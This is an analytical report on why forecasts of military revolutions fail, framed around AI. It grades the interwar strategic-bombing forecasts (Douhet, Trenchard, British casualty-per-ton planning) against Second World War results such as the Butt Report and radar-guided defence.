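# Overpredicted military revolutions: strategic bombing, Strategic Computing, network-centric warfare and what they imply for AI

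## What is a military revolution, and how can a forecast of one be wrong?

A revolution in military affairs, or RMA, is a major change in how wars are fought that occurs when new technology combines with new doctrine (an armed force's settled ideas about how to fight) and new organisation (the units it forms to do so). The usual twentieth-century examples are tank warfare, carrier aviation and nuclear weapons. Governments try to predict these changes because a country that misses one can lose a war in weeks. Sometimes they predict one that does not come, or that comes decades late. An overprediction is a forecast that a technology will have a larger or earlier military effect than it does.

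Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in military revolutions. Daniels (2022), in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, defines AI broadly as technologies that let computers perform tasks requiring human intelligence. Some analysts expect AI to change war little until it reaches a certain level of capability, and a great deal after that. Past overpredictions seem to be a reason to doubt these analysts. How strong a reason depends on what exactly was wrong with the earlier forecasts, which takes a more specific answer than that the predicted revolutions didn't happen.

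### The Pentagon's definition

The idea of a revolution in military affairs (RMA) came from Soviet military writers, and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition, took it up around 1990. The office first circulated *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002) in July 1992. That study named four elements: new technology, new military systems that use it, new ways of operating, and new organisations. *Swords into Stilettos* (Wolborsky 2000) dates the office's better-known definition to 1993, and Air University's *Battlefield of the Future* credits it to the office's director, Andrew Marshall. It defines an RMA as "a major change in the nature of warfare" that results from the innovative use of new technologies together with dramatic changes in doctrine and in operational and organisational concepts. The change must also fundamentally alter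 how armed forces conduct operations.

Two of Krepinevich's four elements have nothing to do with hardware, and Germany's six-week victory over France in 1940 shows why he included them. Krepinevich wrote in *Cavalry to Computer*, a later essay in The National Interest, that the British and French armoured forces were roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality. Both sides also had modern aircraft and radios. But Germany had concentrated its tanks in a few panzer divisions built to break through and keep going. According to *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study for the RAND research institute by Hundley (1999), the French spread theirs more or less evenly through the army as mobile fire support for infantry.

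The word "revolution" refers to the size of the change, not its speed. Krepinevich estimated that the move from the trenches of the First World War to the mechanised armies of the Second took a generation, and that nuclear weapons and the doctrine for them took ten to fifteen years. A forecaster can therefore be right that a revolution is under way and still be wrong about its timing by a decade or more.

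The closest thing to an agreed list of military revolutions is German tank warfare (the blitzkrieg), carrier aviation and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have the strongest claim. Krepinevich thought the shift so radical that it convinced "nearly all observers". Even so, Wolborsky notes that historians have argued over every major twentieth-century candidate, including these three. Some also question how much the technology matters. Tilford (1995) points out in *The Revolution in Military Affairs* that Napoleon's armies transformed war with weapons much like those of a century earlier. The armies of 1914 to 1918 had machine guns, tanks, aircraft and electronic communications, but he thinks the revolution came only after the war.

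Sources disagree about whether strategic bombing was a military revolution. Strategic bombing is air attack on an enemy's cities, industry or transport, meant to win the war directly rather than to support armies. Air University lists it among the revolutions of the years between the world wars. Hundley holds that the aircraft and bombs of that time could not support a revolution, and that it arrived only with nuclear weapons and the means to carry them between continents. Both views are defensible. They differ because the word "revolution" covers several questions, and asking those questions separately resolves the disagreement.

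### Four claims in one forecast

Anyone who forecasts a military revolution asserts four things:

1. The technology will work.
2. It will have the stated effect.
3. Opponents will not offset it.
4. All this will happen by a given time.

Military forecasts have failed on each of the four claims. In the 1950s American designers hoped for a nuclear-powered aircraft with almost unlimited range. The reactor technology existed, but the engine was far too heavy to fly, so the forecast failed on the first claim and the other three were never tested.

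The second claim can fail even when the machine works. At the end of the First World War, Britain had nearly a dozen aircraft carriers of various kinds, and no other navy had any. But the Royal Navy stowed, refuelled and rearmed all its aircraft below deck. As a result, Hundley writes, a first-line British carrier in 1939 held 24 to 30 aircraft, against 80 to 100 on an American or Japanese one. The British ships were also somewhat smaller, but Hundley attributes most of the gap to how the aircraft were handled. The navies that parked aircraft on the flight deck gained the striking power that made the carrier revolutionary.

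Opponents can offset a weapon with a countermeasure, meaning anything that reduces the weapon's effect, such as radar, dispersal or jamming. They can also build the same weapon. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship meant to make all others obsolete. Germany then began building similar ships and had partly closed the gap by 1910.

New weapons take widely varying lengths of time to change warfare, so a forecaster may prefer a generous deadline. The main technical work on the machine gun was complete by the 1870s, but the gun did not transform a European war until September 1914. The atomic bomb went from development to use in about four years. *Signs of a Revolution*, an August 1995 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described Marshall's office as investigating the hypothesis of a military revolution "over the next twenty to fifty years", a forecast that could not be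 called late before 2045.

The four claims also help explain why overprediction is easy. Suppose a forecaster gives the first claim an 80 per cent chance, and each later claim an 80 per cent chance if the ones before it hold. Each step seems likely, but the chance that all four hold is $0.8^4$, or about 41 per cent.

An invented example shows how a forecast can fail on one claim alone. In 2000 a naval staff predicts that by 2015 underwater drones will find nine in ten enemy submarines, so that no submarine can safely leave port. In trials, the drones do find nine in ten submarines of the type the enemy uses, and they enter service in 2012. Then the enemy fits its submarines with a cheap decoy, and the drones find only two in ten. The third claim has failed and the other three have held. Someone who knows only that the forecast was wrong might wrongly conclude that drones can't find submarines,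 and advise the navy to stop work on them just before somebody finds a way to defeat the decoy.

In another version of the story, the enemy never finds a decoy that works, but the drones' batteries are not good enough until 2030. The forecast is then wrong only about the date, and everyone who laughed at the naval staff in 2016 will be badly surprised when the drones work.

Grading real forecasts this way takes two rules. One is that the second claim covers a weapon's effect on an opponent who has not yet adapted to it, while the third covers the effect that remains after the opponent adapts. The other is that a forecast got the date wrong if the technology delivered its promised effect after the deadline, and got one of the first three claims wrong if the technology never delivered it. Both rules are hard to apply cleanly, because opponents start adapting before a weapon arrives and a technology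 that has not delivered so far may still do so.

### Threshold arguments

A threshold argument is the claim that a technology has little effect on military outcomes until its capability passes some level, and a large effect after that. In The National Interest, Krepinevich compared this to water, which cools gradually but freezes only at 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

His best historical example is the cannon. Guns appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers around the 1320s, and for almost a century they made little difference to sieges. Cities that surrendered usually did so because supplies had run out. A commander in 1400 could have pointed to some seventy years of evidence that guns did not take cities. Then, in the 1420s, the number of cities surrendering to artillery fire rose sharply, and within a few decades the defence had lost an advantage it had held for centuries. Several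 improvements had come together: longer barrels gave more range and accuracy, cheaper iron cut the cost of a gun by about a third, and a new way of preparing gunpowder made each shot stronger. (The defenders did find an answer in the sixteenth century. Low, thick-walled fortresses could again hold out for months or years, so a forecast that artillery had finished the fortress for good would have failed on the third claim.)

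On a graph with capability along the bottom and military effect up the side, a threshold argument gives a line that is nearly flat, then steep. A simple formula with that shape is

$$E(c) = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(c-10)}}$$

where $c$ is capability, $E$ is effect as a percentage of its maximum, and the steepest point is at $c = 10$. The units are arbitrary. The table sets this curve beside a technology that improves steadily and never amounts to much, with an effect of $0.3c$.

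| Capability | Effect with a threshold | Effect without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 88.1 | 3.6 |

Up to capability 6, the effects are small in both columns and differ by a percentage point or less, which is far too little to measure in a real war. So if a threshold is possible at all, weak effects so far do not prove that later effects will be weak, and the record to date does not by itself refute the argument.

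The same table is just as unhelpful to the believer, because the flat stretch would look the same whether or not a revolution was coming. The electromagnetic gun, which fires projectiles at several kilometres a second, worked in tests in the 1970s and 1980s. It was still not a usable weapon when Hundley wrote in 1999, because the inside of the barrel wore out quickly, sometimes after a single shot. People think of the cannon as an example because its line eventually climbed. Evidence for a steep part has to come from something other than the flat part, such as an account of what changes at the threshold and why. It also helps if the proponent says where the threshold is, because the argument then fails if capability passes that point and nothing happens. Without a stated threshold, the proponent can always claim that it lies further ahead.

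The threshold for AI is unsettled. Many of these arguments place it at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but authors define AGI differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, requiring a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and able to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system without such autonomy could meet an economic definition of AGI, and that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI on any definition. The threshold that matters for war might therefore be a narrower capability than AGI. Mandle's sceptical *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, written around the start of 2025, also implies a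 threshold. It argues that small drones with AI-aided targeting had not changed strategic outcomes in Ukraine, but allows that fully autonomous swarms could be revolutionary.

In the boldest version, crossing the threshold gives one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals despite their resistance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the hypothesis that an unchecked race would at some point let the leading power neutralise any adversary quickly and at little cost. No state had gained such a lead by November 2025, when *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) found no AI breakthrough with the potential to undermine American military superiority. But armed forces were using AI. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools were helping American forces in the war on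 Iran to sift vast amounts of data in seconds, as The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* reported. A reader of the table would expect a technology to be useful but not yet decisive around the third row, in either column.

### Three forecasts that disappointed

The three cases that follow span most of a century. In the 1920s and 1930s, air theorists forecast that strategic bombing would decide the next great war, and the Second World War tested that forecast. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran Strategic Computing, a programme to build machine intelligence for military use. In the 1990s, American strategists forecast an information-age revolution. Their doctrine of network-centric warfare held that linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network multiplies combat power, and the wars after 2001 tested it.

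This report grades each forecast separately on each of the four claims. It covers these three forecasts because they disappointed, so they cannot show how often forecasts of military revolution fail, but they can show which claims were wrong in each case.

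## What did interwar air theorists predict, and on what evidence?

Between the world wars, a small group of airmen predicted that bombers would decide the next great war in days or weeks by attacking cities while the armies were still mobilising. The boldest was Giulio Douhet, an Italian artillery officer who commanded one of the first army air units but never trained as a pilot. By December 1914, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Douhet* (2011), he wanted Italy to build 500 bombers able to drop 125 tons a day on Austrian or German targets. The army rejected his ideas and later jailed him for a year for attacking its leadership. It took him back after the disastrous defeat at Caporetto in 1917 bore out much of what he had said.

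### Douhet's argument

Douhet (1921), in *The Command of the Air*, reasoned from trench warfare that every improvement in firearms helped the defender. If attackers need a minute to cross open ground, two can take a trench from a lone soldier who fires one shot a minute, but it takes 31 if he fires thirty. Douhet concluded that armies would remain deadlocked and that a country wanting a quick decision would have to look beyond ground warfare.

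Aircraft could fly over the deadlock on the ground, and Douhet believed that nothing could stop them. Bombers didn't have to follow roads, so a defender couldn't know which way they would come. Fighters waiting on the ground had seldom taken off in time to intercept a raid, and anti-aircraft guns hit aircraft only by luck. Douhet also argued that if an enemy air force could reach twenty targets, the defender would have to station an equal force at each one, or twenty times as many aircraft in all, because the attacker could concentrate on any of them. This assumes that defending fighters can't reach the threatened target in time, which was reasonable until radar made it possible to detect approaching bombers early enough.

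Douhet concluded that the only real defence was to strike first and destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground, along with the airfields and factories that supported them. A side that managed this would have what he called command of the air, meaning that it could fly and stop its enemy from flying. If both sides attacked at once, he thought each should ignore the other's bombers, accept the damage and try to inflict more.

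The last step went from damage to surrender. Douhet thought civilians would break much sooner than soldiers. He wrote that an infantry regiment might fight on after losing two-thirds of its men, but a factory's workers would scatter once they saw a single machine shop destroyed. He also thought the speed of destruction mattered more than the amount, and that a quarter of the destruction of the First World War would have been enough to end it if it had come in eight days. He predicted that after a few days of bombing, people would flee the cities and then "rise up and demand an end to the war", before their army and navy had mobilised. Douhet considered this more humane than trench warfare because fewer people might die.

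This forecast made all four claims of a military revolution and said the revolution could happen almost immediately. Douhet insisted that the aircraft and bombs already existed, and called what he described "a present possibility, not one in the distant future". His claim about effect was that bombs would wreck cities and that wrecked cities would force governments to give in, but he offered calculations only for the first part.

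### Douhet's arithmetic

Douhet assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. Destroying a circle 500 metres across, which has a hundred times the area, would therefore take 10 tons. He allowed another 10 tons for the metal casings, which made 20 tons of bombs, a load for a squadron of ten aircraft carrying two tons each. A thousand bombers would form a hundred such squadrons, and if half of them flew each day, they could destroy fifty targets daily. He added that all thousand bombers, at a million lire each, would cost about as much as one large battleship.

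The sum works only if the bombs fall in a perfect pattern without overlapping. Douhet knew that crews would have to practise spreading them evenly, but he left no margin for failure. Suppose instead that his hundred bombs land at random inside the circle. Each one misses 99 per cent of the area, so the share that all of them miss is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

More than a third of the target survives, even though every bomb falls inside it. Cutting the surviving share to 5 per cent takes about 300 bombs, or 60 tons, three times Douhet's figure. The 25-metre radius was also optimistic. Richard Kohn and Joseph Harahan, who introduced the 1983 edition, wrote that Douhet "vastly overestimated the physical destructiveness of a ton of bombs".

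Douhet's main example was Treviso, a town near Venice. Austro-Hungarian aircraft attacked it 32 times between April 1916 and October 1918, dropping about 1,500 bombs, which he put at 75 tons, on roughly a square kilometre. The first raids killed 30 civilians and wounded 50, and the inhabitants then left. By his formula, 80 tons should destroy a town of that size, and he concluded that the same bombs, with the right mix of incendiaries and gas, would have wiped out Treviso if they had fallen in one day. He may have been right, but he had only observed a town surviving 75 tons spread over two and a half years. He used the formula to predict the effect of dropping them all at once, which was what he needed to prove.

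Douhet had even less evidence for civilian panic. He cited Brescia, where mourners at a funeral for air-raid victims panicked because one of them mistook a bird for an enemy aircraft. This incident is weak evidence that bombing would lead a population to overthrow its government's war policy.

Douhet nevertheless claimed "mathematical certainty" in six places in the book, by Pixley's count in *False Gospel for Airpower Strategy* (2005). Pixley also points out that Douhet was writing for Italians, whose country was poor and protected by the Alps. Douhet did not think his scheme suited every country, least of all the United States.

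### Trenchard, Mitchell and the Tactical School

British advocates of bombing reached similar conclusions mostly independently of Douhet. *The Command of the Air* had no published English translation until the 1940s, and a 1944 British review with the same title remarked that few of Douhet's British critics had read him in Italian. The leading British advocate was Hugh Trenchard, who commanded the Royal Air Force (RAF) from 1919 to 1929. *The Air Campaign* (Mets, 1999) distinguishes the two men mainly by their targets. Both hoped to break civilian morale, but Douhet wanted to attack civilians directly, while Trenchard wanted to bomb the industry and infrastructure that supported them.

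In his despatch on the British bombing of Germany in 1918, Trenchard wrote that the moral effect of bombing was twenty times the material effect. He based this ratio on impression rather than measurement. If most of a raid's effect is psychological, photographs showing little physical damage can't prove that the raid failed.

Billy Mitchell, the best-known American advocate, became famous in 1921, when his bombers sank a former German battleship in a trial. He met Douhet the following year. Mets thinks Mitchell moved closer to Douhet's views after 1925, when the army court-martialled him for attacking his superiors in public. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought Mitchell's ideas were more about how to fight battles than how to win wars from the air.

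The Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, developed a different theory in the 1930s. Its instructors saw an economy as a web in which many industries depend on a few. Suppose every aircraft engine in a country needs a certain bearing, and three factories make all of those bearings. Destroying those three factories would stop engine production with far fewer bombs than destroying a hundred engine plants. The Americans built their plans around small targets, which Douhet had dismissed as not worth attacking, and the Air Corps chose to bomb industry by day, from high altitude and in formation.

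This version relied less on panic than Douhet's but required much more information. Planners had to know which factories mattered, and crews had to find and hit a single building from several miles up. The enemy also had to lack stockpiles, substitutes and the time to move its machinery. Even accurate bombing could leave the economy running if planners chose the wrong factories or the enemy could replace or relocate production.

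### What the raids on Britain had shown

The best evidence available to the British came from their own cities. Germany bombed Britain with airships from 1915 and also with large aeroplanes from 1917. In 1924 the under-secretary for air told Parliament that enemy aircraft had killed 1,413 people and injured 3,407 (Hansard, *Air Defence*). Aeroplanes caused more than half of these casualties. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), on the British government's history blog, counts 52 aeroplane raids, which killed 836 people and wounded 1,982. The worst raid, on 13 June 1917, killed 162 and injured 432.

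More than ten times as many British soldiers died on the first day of the Somme as German air raids killed in Britain in four years. But the raids badly frightened the government. Robertson's (1998) *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars* describes a political crisis after the daylight attacks of June and July 1917, when critics blamed the air services for failing to stop them. The government responded by creating the RAF.

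Officials also worried about how Londoners had behaved. During the winter of 1917–18, more than 100,000 people sheltered in the Underground night after night, and once, in February, as many as 300,000 did. In 1924 Britain's first committee on air raid precautions looked at this evidence and at reports of lost work in railways and factories. It concluded that the moral effect of a future air attack would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect.

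The same facts may show only that people were taking a sensible precaution when they went underground during raids, since the city had no proper shelters. One west London mother wrote to her brother in October 1917 that she had "got past the stage of being nervous" and only worried until the children were safe downstairs. A single letter doesn't settle the matter either, but the committee was treating this precaution as a sign of panic.

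Britain could also learn from its own bombing of Germany in the First World War. Intelligence teams that inspected the targets found less damage than the official assessment claimed, and losses of aircraft and crews were far higher. Those findings should have lowered expectations of bombing, but RAF doctrine followed the official assessment.

### Fifty casualties per ton

The Air Staff, the RAF's planning body, turned the raids on Britain into a rule for predicting casualties. Richard Titmuss traced the rule's history in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of his official history of Britain's wartime social services. German aircraft had dropped about 300 tons of bombs and caused 4,820 casualties (dead and injured), or 16 per ton. For London alone, the Air Staff calculated 52 per ton for sixteen night raids and 121 per ton for the two day raids. In 1924 it settled on 50 per ton for densely populated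 areas such as London, and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

To forecast the casualties of a whole campaign, officials then needed only to multiply:

$$C = r \times w \times d$$

Here $r$ is casualties per ton, $w$ is tons of bombs dropped per day, and $d$ is the number of days. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, assumed sixty days of bombing and estimated that it would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At 50 casualties per ton, that total implies about 600 tons a day, since $50 \times 600 \times 60 = 1{,}800{,}000$.

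The table holds the sixty days and the 600 tons constant and changes only the raids used to calculate the casualty rate. Two of the rates come from the Spanish Civil War and reached British officials shortly before the Second World War.

| Raids used | Casualties per ton | Casualties in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| All raids on Britain, 1914–18 | 16 | 576,000 |
| London night raids, as rounded by the Air Staff | 50 | 1,800,000 |
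| London day raids | 121 | 4,356,000 |
| Barcelona, March 1938 | 72 | 2,592,000 |
| Barcelona, almost the whole civil war | 17.2 | 619,000 |

The highest forecast is more than seven times the lowest, and all are based on real raids. British officials chose the alarming figure for Barcelona too. According to Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, the Air Raid Precautions Department took its rate of 72 casualties per ton from a few days of bombing in March 1938, when 42 tons reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later, the Home Office received figures for 730 tons, which gave 17.2 casualties per ton. The files don't make clear whether all the departments concerned saw them.

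Titmuss also took apart the 52 behind the Air Staff's rule. The sixteen night raids had killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff divided that by an estimated 21 tons of bombs. The official air history put the weight at about 24.5 tons. The casualties included 130 people hit by shells from anti-aircraft guns and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Leaving those out and using the larger tonnage gives

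$$\frac{1{,}088 - 158}{24.5} \approx 38$$

Another 123 of the casualties came from one disaster at a printing works. The Air Staff also made copying errors, at one point using 532 injured where the true figure was 432. Since 432 is also the number injured on 13 June 1917, the error probably inflated the casualty rate for day raids.

The Air Staff had reason to adopt a casualty rate above the average for all of Britain, which was too low for London because many bombs had fallen on thinly populated places. It also did not simply choose the most alarming number. In 1924 it expected three-quarters of the bombs to fall by day, and on that assumption its own figures gave a London rate of about 104 casualties per ton, twice the rate it adopted.

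The worse mistake was to treat 50 casualties per ton as a constant. Nobody would have stayed in London through sixty days of such bombing, and a half-empty city suffers fewer casualties per ton, as Treviso had shown. The planners also expected attacks on ports and provincial towns, many less crowded than London, yet their national total depends on applying the London rate everywhere. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure had come from.

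The casualty rate made the forecasts large, but they grew because officials raised their estimates of the weight of bombs. The worst German raid of the First World War had dropped three tons on London. In 1922 the official estimate for a new war was 75 tons a day. It rose to 150 in 1934 and 644 in 1937, and in March 1939 the Air Ministry expected 700 tons a day for the first fortnight. For the 1937 figure, the Air Staff assumed that by April 1939 Germany would have 1,710 bombers able to drop 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, then more for bad weather, British defences and accidents. It also warned that Germany might drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours, which at 50 casualties per ton meant 175,000 dead and injured.

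### Who gained from the forecasts, and who doubted them

Air forces had an institutional interest in believing in bombing. The RAF shrank quickly after 1918, and its home-defence squadrons fell from 348 aeroplanes at the armistice to 76 in 1924. The army and navy wanted to end its independence. An air force had a much stronger case for being a separate service if bombers could win a war by themselves than if aircraft only helped armies and fleets. Robertson finds that Trenchard's claims for the bomber became more extreme as he defended the RAF's independence. Douhet openly asked for smaller armies and navies to pay for a larger air force. In 1933 the head of the US Army Air Corps sent thirty copies of an article on Douhet's theories to the chairman of the House Committee on Military Affairs.

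The RAF did little to test its beliefs. Its officers took their policing of the empire from the air as proof of what bombers could do, although the tribesmen they bombed had no aircraft and almost no way to hit back. The RAF held large exercises between 1927 and 1935, but Robertson argues that their design tended to confirm what the Air Staff already thought. Examiners for the RAF's staff college looked for one answer, that the proper use of air power was an offensive against enemy morale, which gave officers who doubted this a reason to keep quiet.

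People with nothing to gain from a bigger air force believed much the same, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. In October 1936, Lloyd's and the insurance companies decided to refuse war-risk insurance on property. In 1938, a committee of eminent London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neuroses in the first six months.

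Sceptics tended to attack one part of the theory at a time. Admiral Giuseppe Fioravanzo, an Italian supporter of aircraft carriers, argued that an air force would wear out with use and might grow weaker as the war went on. This was a serious objection to a plan that relied on bombing at full strength every day, and Pixley finds that Douhet, who usually answered his critics well, dismissed it. Pixley also notes that Douhet's Italian opponents argued with him at length about aircraft carriers but hardly questioned his estimates of what bombs would do to a city.

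In Britain, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane objected in *ARP* (1938) to the way people discussed protection from gas and bombs. No gas mask would save someone in a room full of pure phosgene, but a mask would keep its wearer safe in air where a single breath would probably kill an unprotected person. A direct hit from a huge bomb could defeat almost any shelter, but shelters could still save most of the people who used them. Douhet's forecast depended on civilians being helpless, and Haldane argued that even imperfect protection could make them much less so.

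Evidence against the prediction of mass panic was also available. A War Office inquiry reported in 1922 that the First World War had produced no new nervous disorders. In May 1939 the professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the civil war had brought no marked rise in acute mental illness there. Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found hardly any evidence that the fear of collapsing morale was based on more than instinct.

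### How the forecasts weighed on policy in 1938

Politicians had been passing the warning on to the public for years. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then a senior minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through" and that no power on earth could protect the man in the street. He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. This was Douhet's logic, although Baldwin offered it as a horror to avoid. Baldwin's phrase was true if it meant that no defence could stop every bomber, but Douhet's theory needed enough bombers to get through, day after day, to end a war. In 1934 Winston Churchill told the House that bombing would drive at least three or four million Londoners into the open country.

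By 1938 these expectations were shaping government plans. The War Office, the Home Office and the police spent months discussing a request for some 17,000 regular troops to control the flight from London and prevent panic at railway stations. Civil servants estimating property damage could use either of two rates from the First World War, £14,250 per ton of bombs for the whole war or £35,000 for its worst twelve months. They used the higher rate and predicted up to £550 million of damage in three weeks. The lower rate would have given about £224 million.

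At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to picture "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. Robertson calls the effect of this fear on British foreign policy a paralysing restraint. How much it mattered at Munich is harder to say, because ministers had other reasons to avoid war, including a small army and a public that remembered the last war. The Air Staff did not expect Germany to be ready to drop 644 tons a day until April 1939, seven months after the crisis.

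After Munich, preparations sped up. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds for air-raid casualties. The Home Office worked out that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass graves and lime instead. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities 1 million burial forms.

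## What did strategic bombing achieve in the Second World War?

The attack that British officials had prepared for did not come in September 1939. Germany began its mass raids on London a year later, killing thousands of people but not bringing the government close to surrender. Britain and the United States then bombed Germany far more heavily than the planners of the 1920s had imagined, and Germany fought on until Allied armies had overrun most of it. By then, though, bombing had wrecked the German economy, so the interwar theorists were partly right.

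### Casualties in Britain

Officials had planned for 50 to 72 casualties per ton of bombs. The actual figure for night raids on London and other large cities was 15 to 20, according to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a chapter of Titmuss's official history. Each ton killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, most of them slightly. About 60,000 civilians died in Britain during the whole war, a tenth of the number the Committee of Imperial Defence had assumed would die in sixty days.

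The planners had also overestimated how many tons of bombs would fall. Their last forecast was nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight, more than German bombers dropped on London in the entire war.

More accurate casualty rates were available before the war. The averages for all the raids on Britain in 1914–18 and for Barcelona over almost the whole Spanish Civil War both fall within the range that British cities later experienced. The match is partly luck, because the 1914–18 average included many bombs that fell on thinly populated places, while in 1940 people in crowded places had shelters. Titmuss attributed the low wartime rate partly to shelters and evacuation.

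Britain's hospital planning shows how far air-raid casualties were overestimated. In October 1941 Churchill, by then prime minister, wrote to Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, complaining that Britain had provided 750,000 beds for air-raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000. In the letter, quoted in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (Biddle 2002), he also said the Air Staff's exaggerated picture was partly to blame for the decision to desert Czechoslovakia. His figure of 750,000 may be too high, since the emergency hospital scheme had aimed at 300,000 beds in 1939, but even 300,000 was fifty times the number he said were needed.

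Bombing left more people homeless than anybody had expected. A ton of bombs on a built-up area drove about 80 people out of their homes temporarily and another 35 permanently, and some 2.25 million people became homeless between September 1940 and June 1941. The authorities had stocked up on burial forms, but they mostly needed temporary housing and builders.

### Finding the target

On the night of 15 May 1940, Britain sent 96 bombers to attack oil plants, railways and factories in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Only 24 crews claimed to have found their targets (Wang, 2026, *Understanding Optimism*). The crews were navigating in the dark over a blacked-out country because German fighters had already made daylight raids too dangerous.

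British planners underestimated how hard it was to hit a target. A plan of January 1941 to attack German oil assumed that half the bombers would find their targets and that their bombs would land within about 300 yards of the aiming point. Yet photographs from the previous month showed no major damage to two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, where nearly 300 aircraft had reportedly dropped over 260 tons of bombs. By April the Air Staff thought the usual error was nearer 1,000 yards. That spreads the same bombs over $(1000/300)^2 \approx 11$ times the area, so a plan that needed 100 aircraft would need about 1,100.

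Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, then ordered a proper check. A civil servant named Butt compared more than 600 photographs, which night bombers had taken in June and July 1941, with the crews' own reports. His test was generous. An aircraft passed if its photograph showed a place within five miles of the target, a circle of over 75 square miles. The Butt Report of August 1941 gave these results for aircraft that had reportedly attacked their targets:

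| Raids | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| No moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the bombers that set out did not claim to have attacked. Only about one in five of all the bombers that set out ($\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 22$ per cent) came within five miles of their targets.

Senior officers objected that the weather had been bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights. One thought squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, although Arthur Harris, who later led Bomber Command, thought they gave them to the best. These objections could not explain why the error was five miles rather than 300 yards. Postwar studies estimated that 49 per cent of the bombs the command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

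The Air Staff responded by choosing bigger targets. It took the German raid on Coventry in November 1940, about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants, and estimated that the city's economic activity had fallen by 63 per cent and taken 35 days to recover. Six such raids, it supposed, would put a town beyond recovery. Doing this to 43 German towns with 15 million people would take

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{800} = 18{,}750 \text{ tons a month}$$

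on the towns themselves. If a quarter of the bombers found them, the force would have to carry 75,000 tons a month, which meant 4,000 heavy bombers. Portal told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

This was the same kind of reasoning as the prewar rule for casualties, and Churchill rejected it. He answered that the effects of bombing had so far proved greatly exaggerated, and that German war industry might carry on even if every town became largely uninhabitable. But Britain had no other way to strike at Germany, so the offensive went ahead. In February 1942 attacks on whole cities became official policy.

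New radio aids helped crews navigate, but not accurately enough to hit a factory. According to *The Crucible of War*, the Government of Canada's official history of its air force, one of these aids, Gee, could locate a bomber only to within a diamond-shaped area three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide. The book also reports that on one raid on Berlin, only five of 468 bombing photographs showed places within three miles of the aiming point. The bombers still destroyed thirteen industrial works and more than 2,000 houses, because bombs could miss the aiming point by miles and still hit the city.

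The Americans bombed by day, which made it easier to aim. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official inquiry based on German records and interviews with most of the surviving leaders, found that about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of them. The figure peaked at 70 per cent in February 1945. Cloud was a constant problem. In the bad weather of the last winter of the war, 42 per cent of the US Eighth Air Force's bombs fell more than five miles from their targets, according to Biddle's *Air Power and Warfare*, written for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute in 2019.

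### Radar, fighters and Schweinfurt

Douhet had believed that a defender could not know where bombers would come from. Radar removed that advantage. A radar station sends out a radio pulse and times the echo from an aircraft. The distance is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time until the echo returns. An echo after a thousandth of a second means an aircraft 150 kilometres away, or about 93 miles.

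British coastal stations passed such readings to control rooms, where staff plotted each raid on a map. Observers on the ground tracked the bombers after they crossed the coast, and controllers guided fighters towards them by radio. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour needed 28 minutes to cover those 93 miles, and a fighter could climb to 20,000 feet in roughly ten minutes. One group of fighters could therefore wait on the ground and defend many possible targets, which Douhet had thought impossible.

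The system worked much less well at night, when a pilot had to get very close to see anything. Sholto Douglas took over Britain's fighters in November 1940. In his despatch *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (Douglas, 1948, The Gazette), he called the night bomber the most urgent problem he faced. Radar could hardly guide a fighter to a low-flying aircraft, so he wrote that night interceptions would have been rare if anti-aircraft guns had not forced the bombers to fly high. Britain also interfered with the radio beams that guided German crews to their targets, and Douglas reported that this interference and other decoys led a great many bombers astray.

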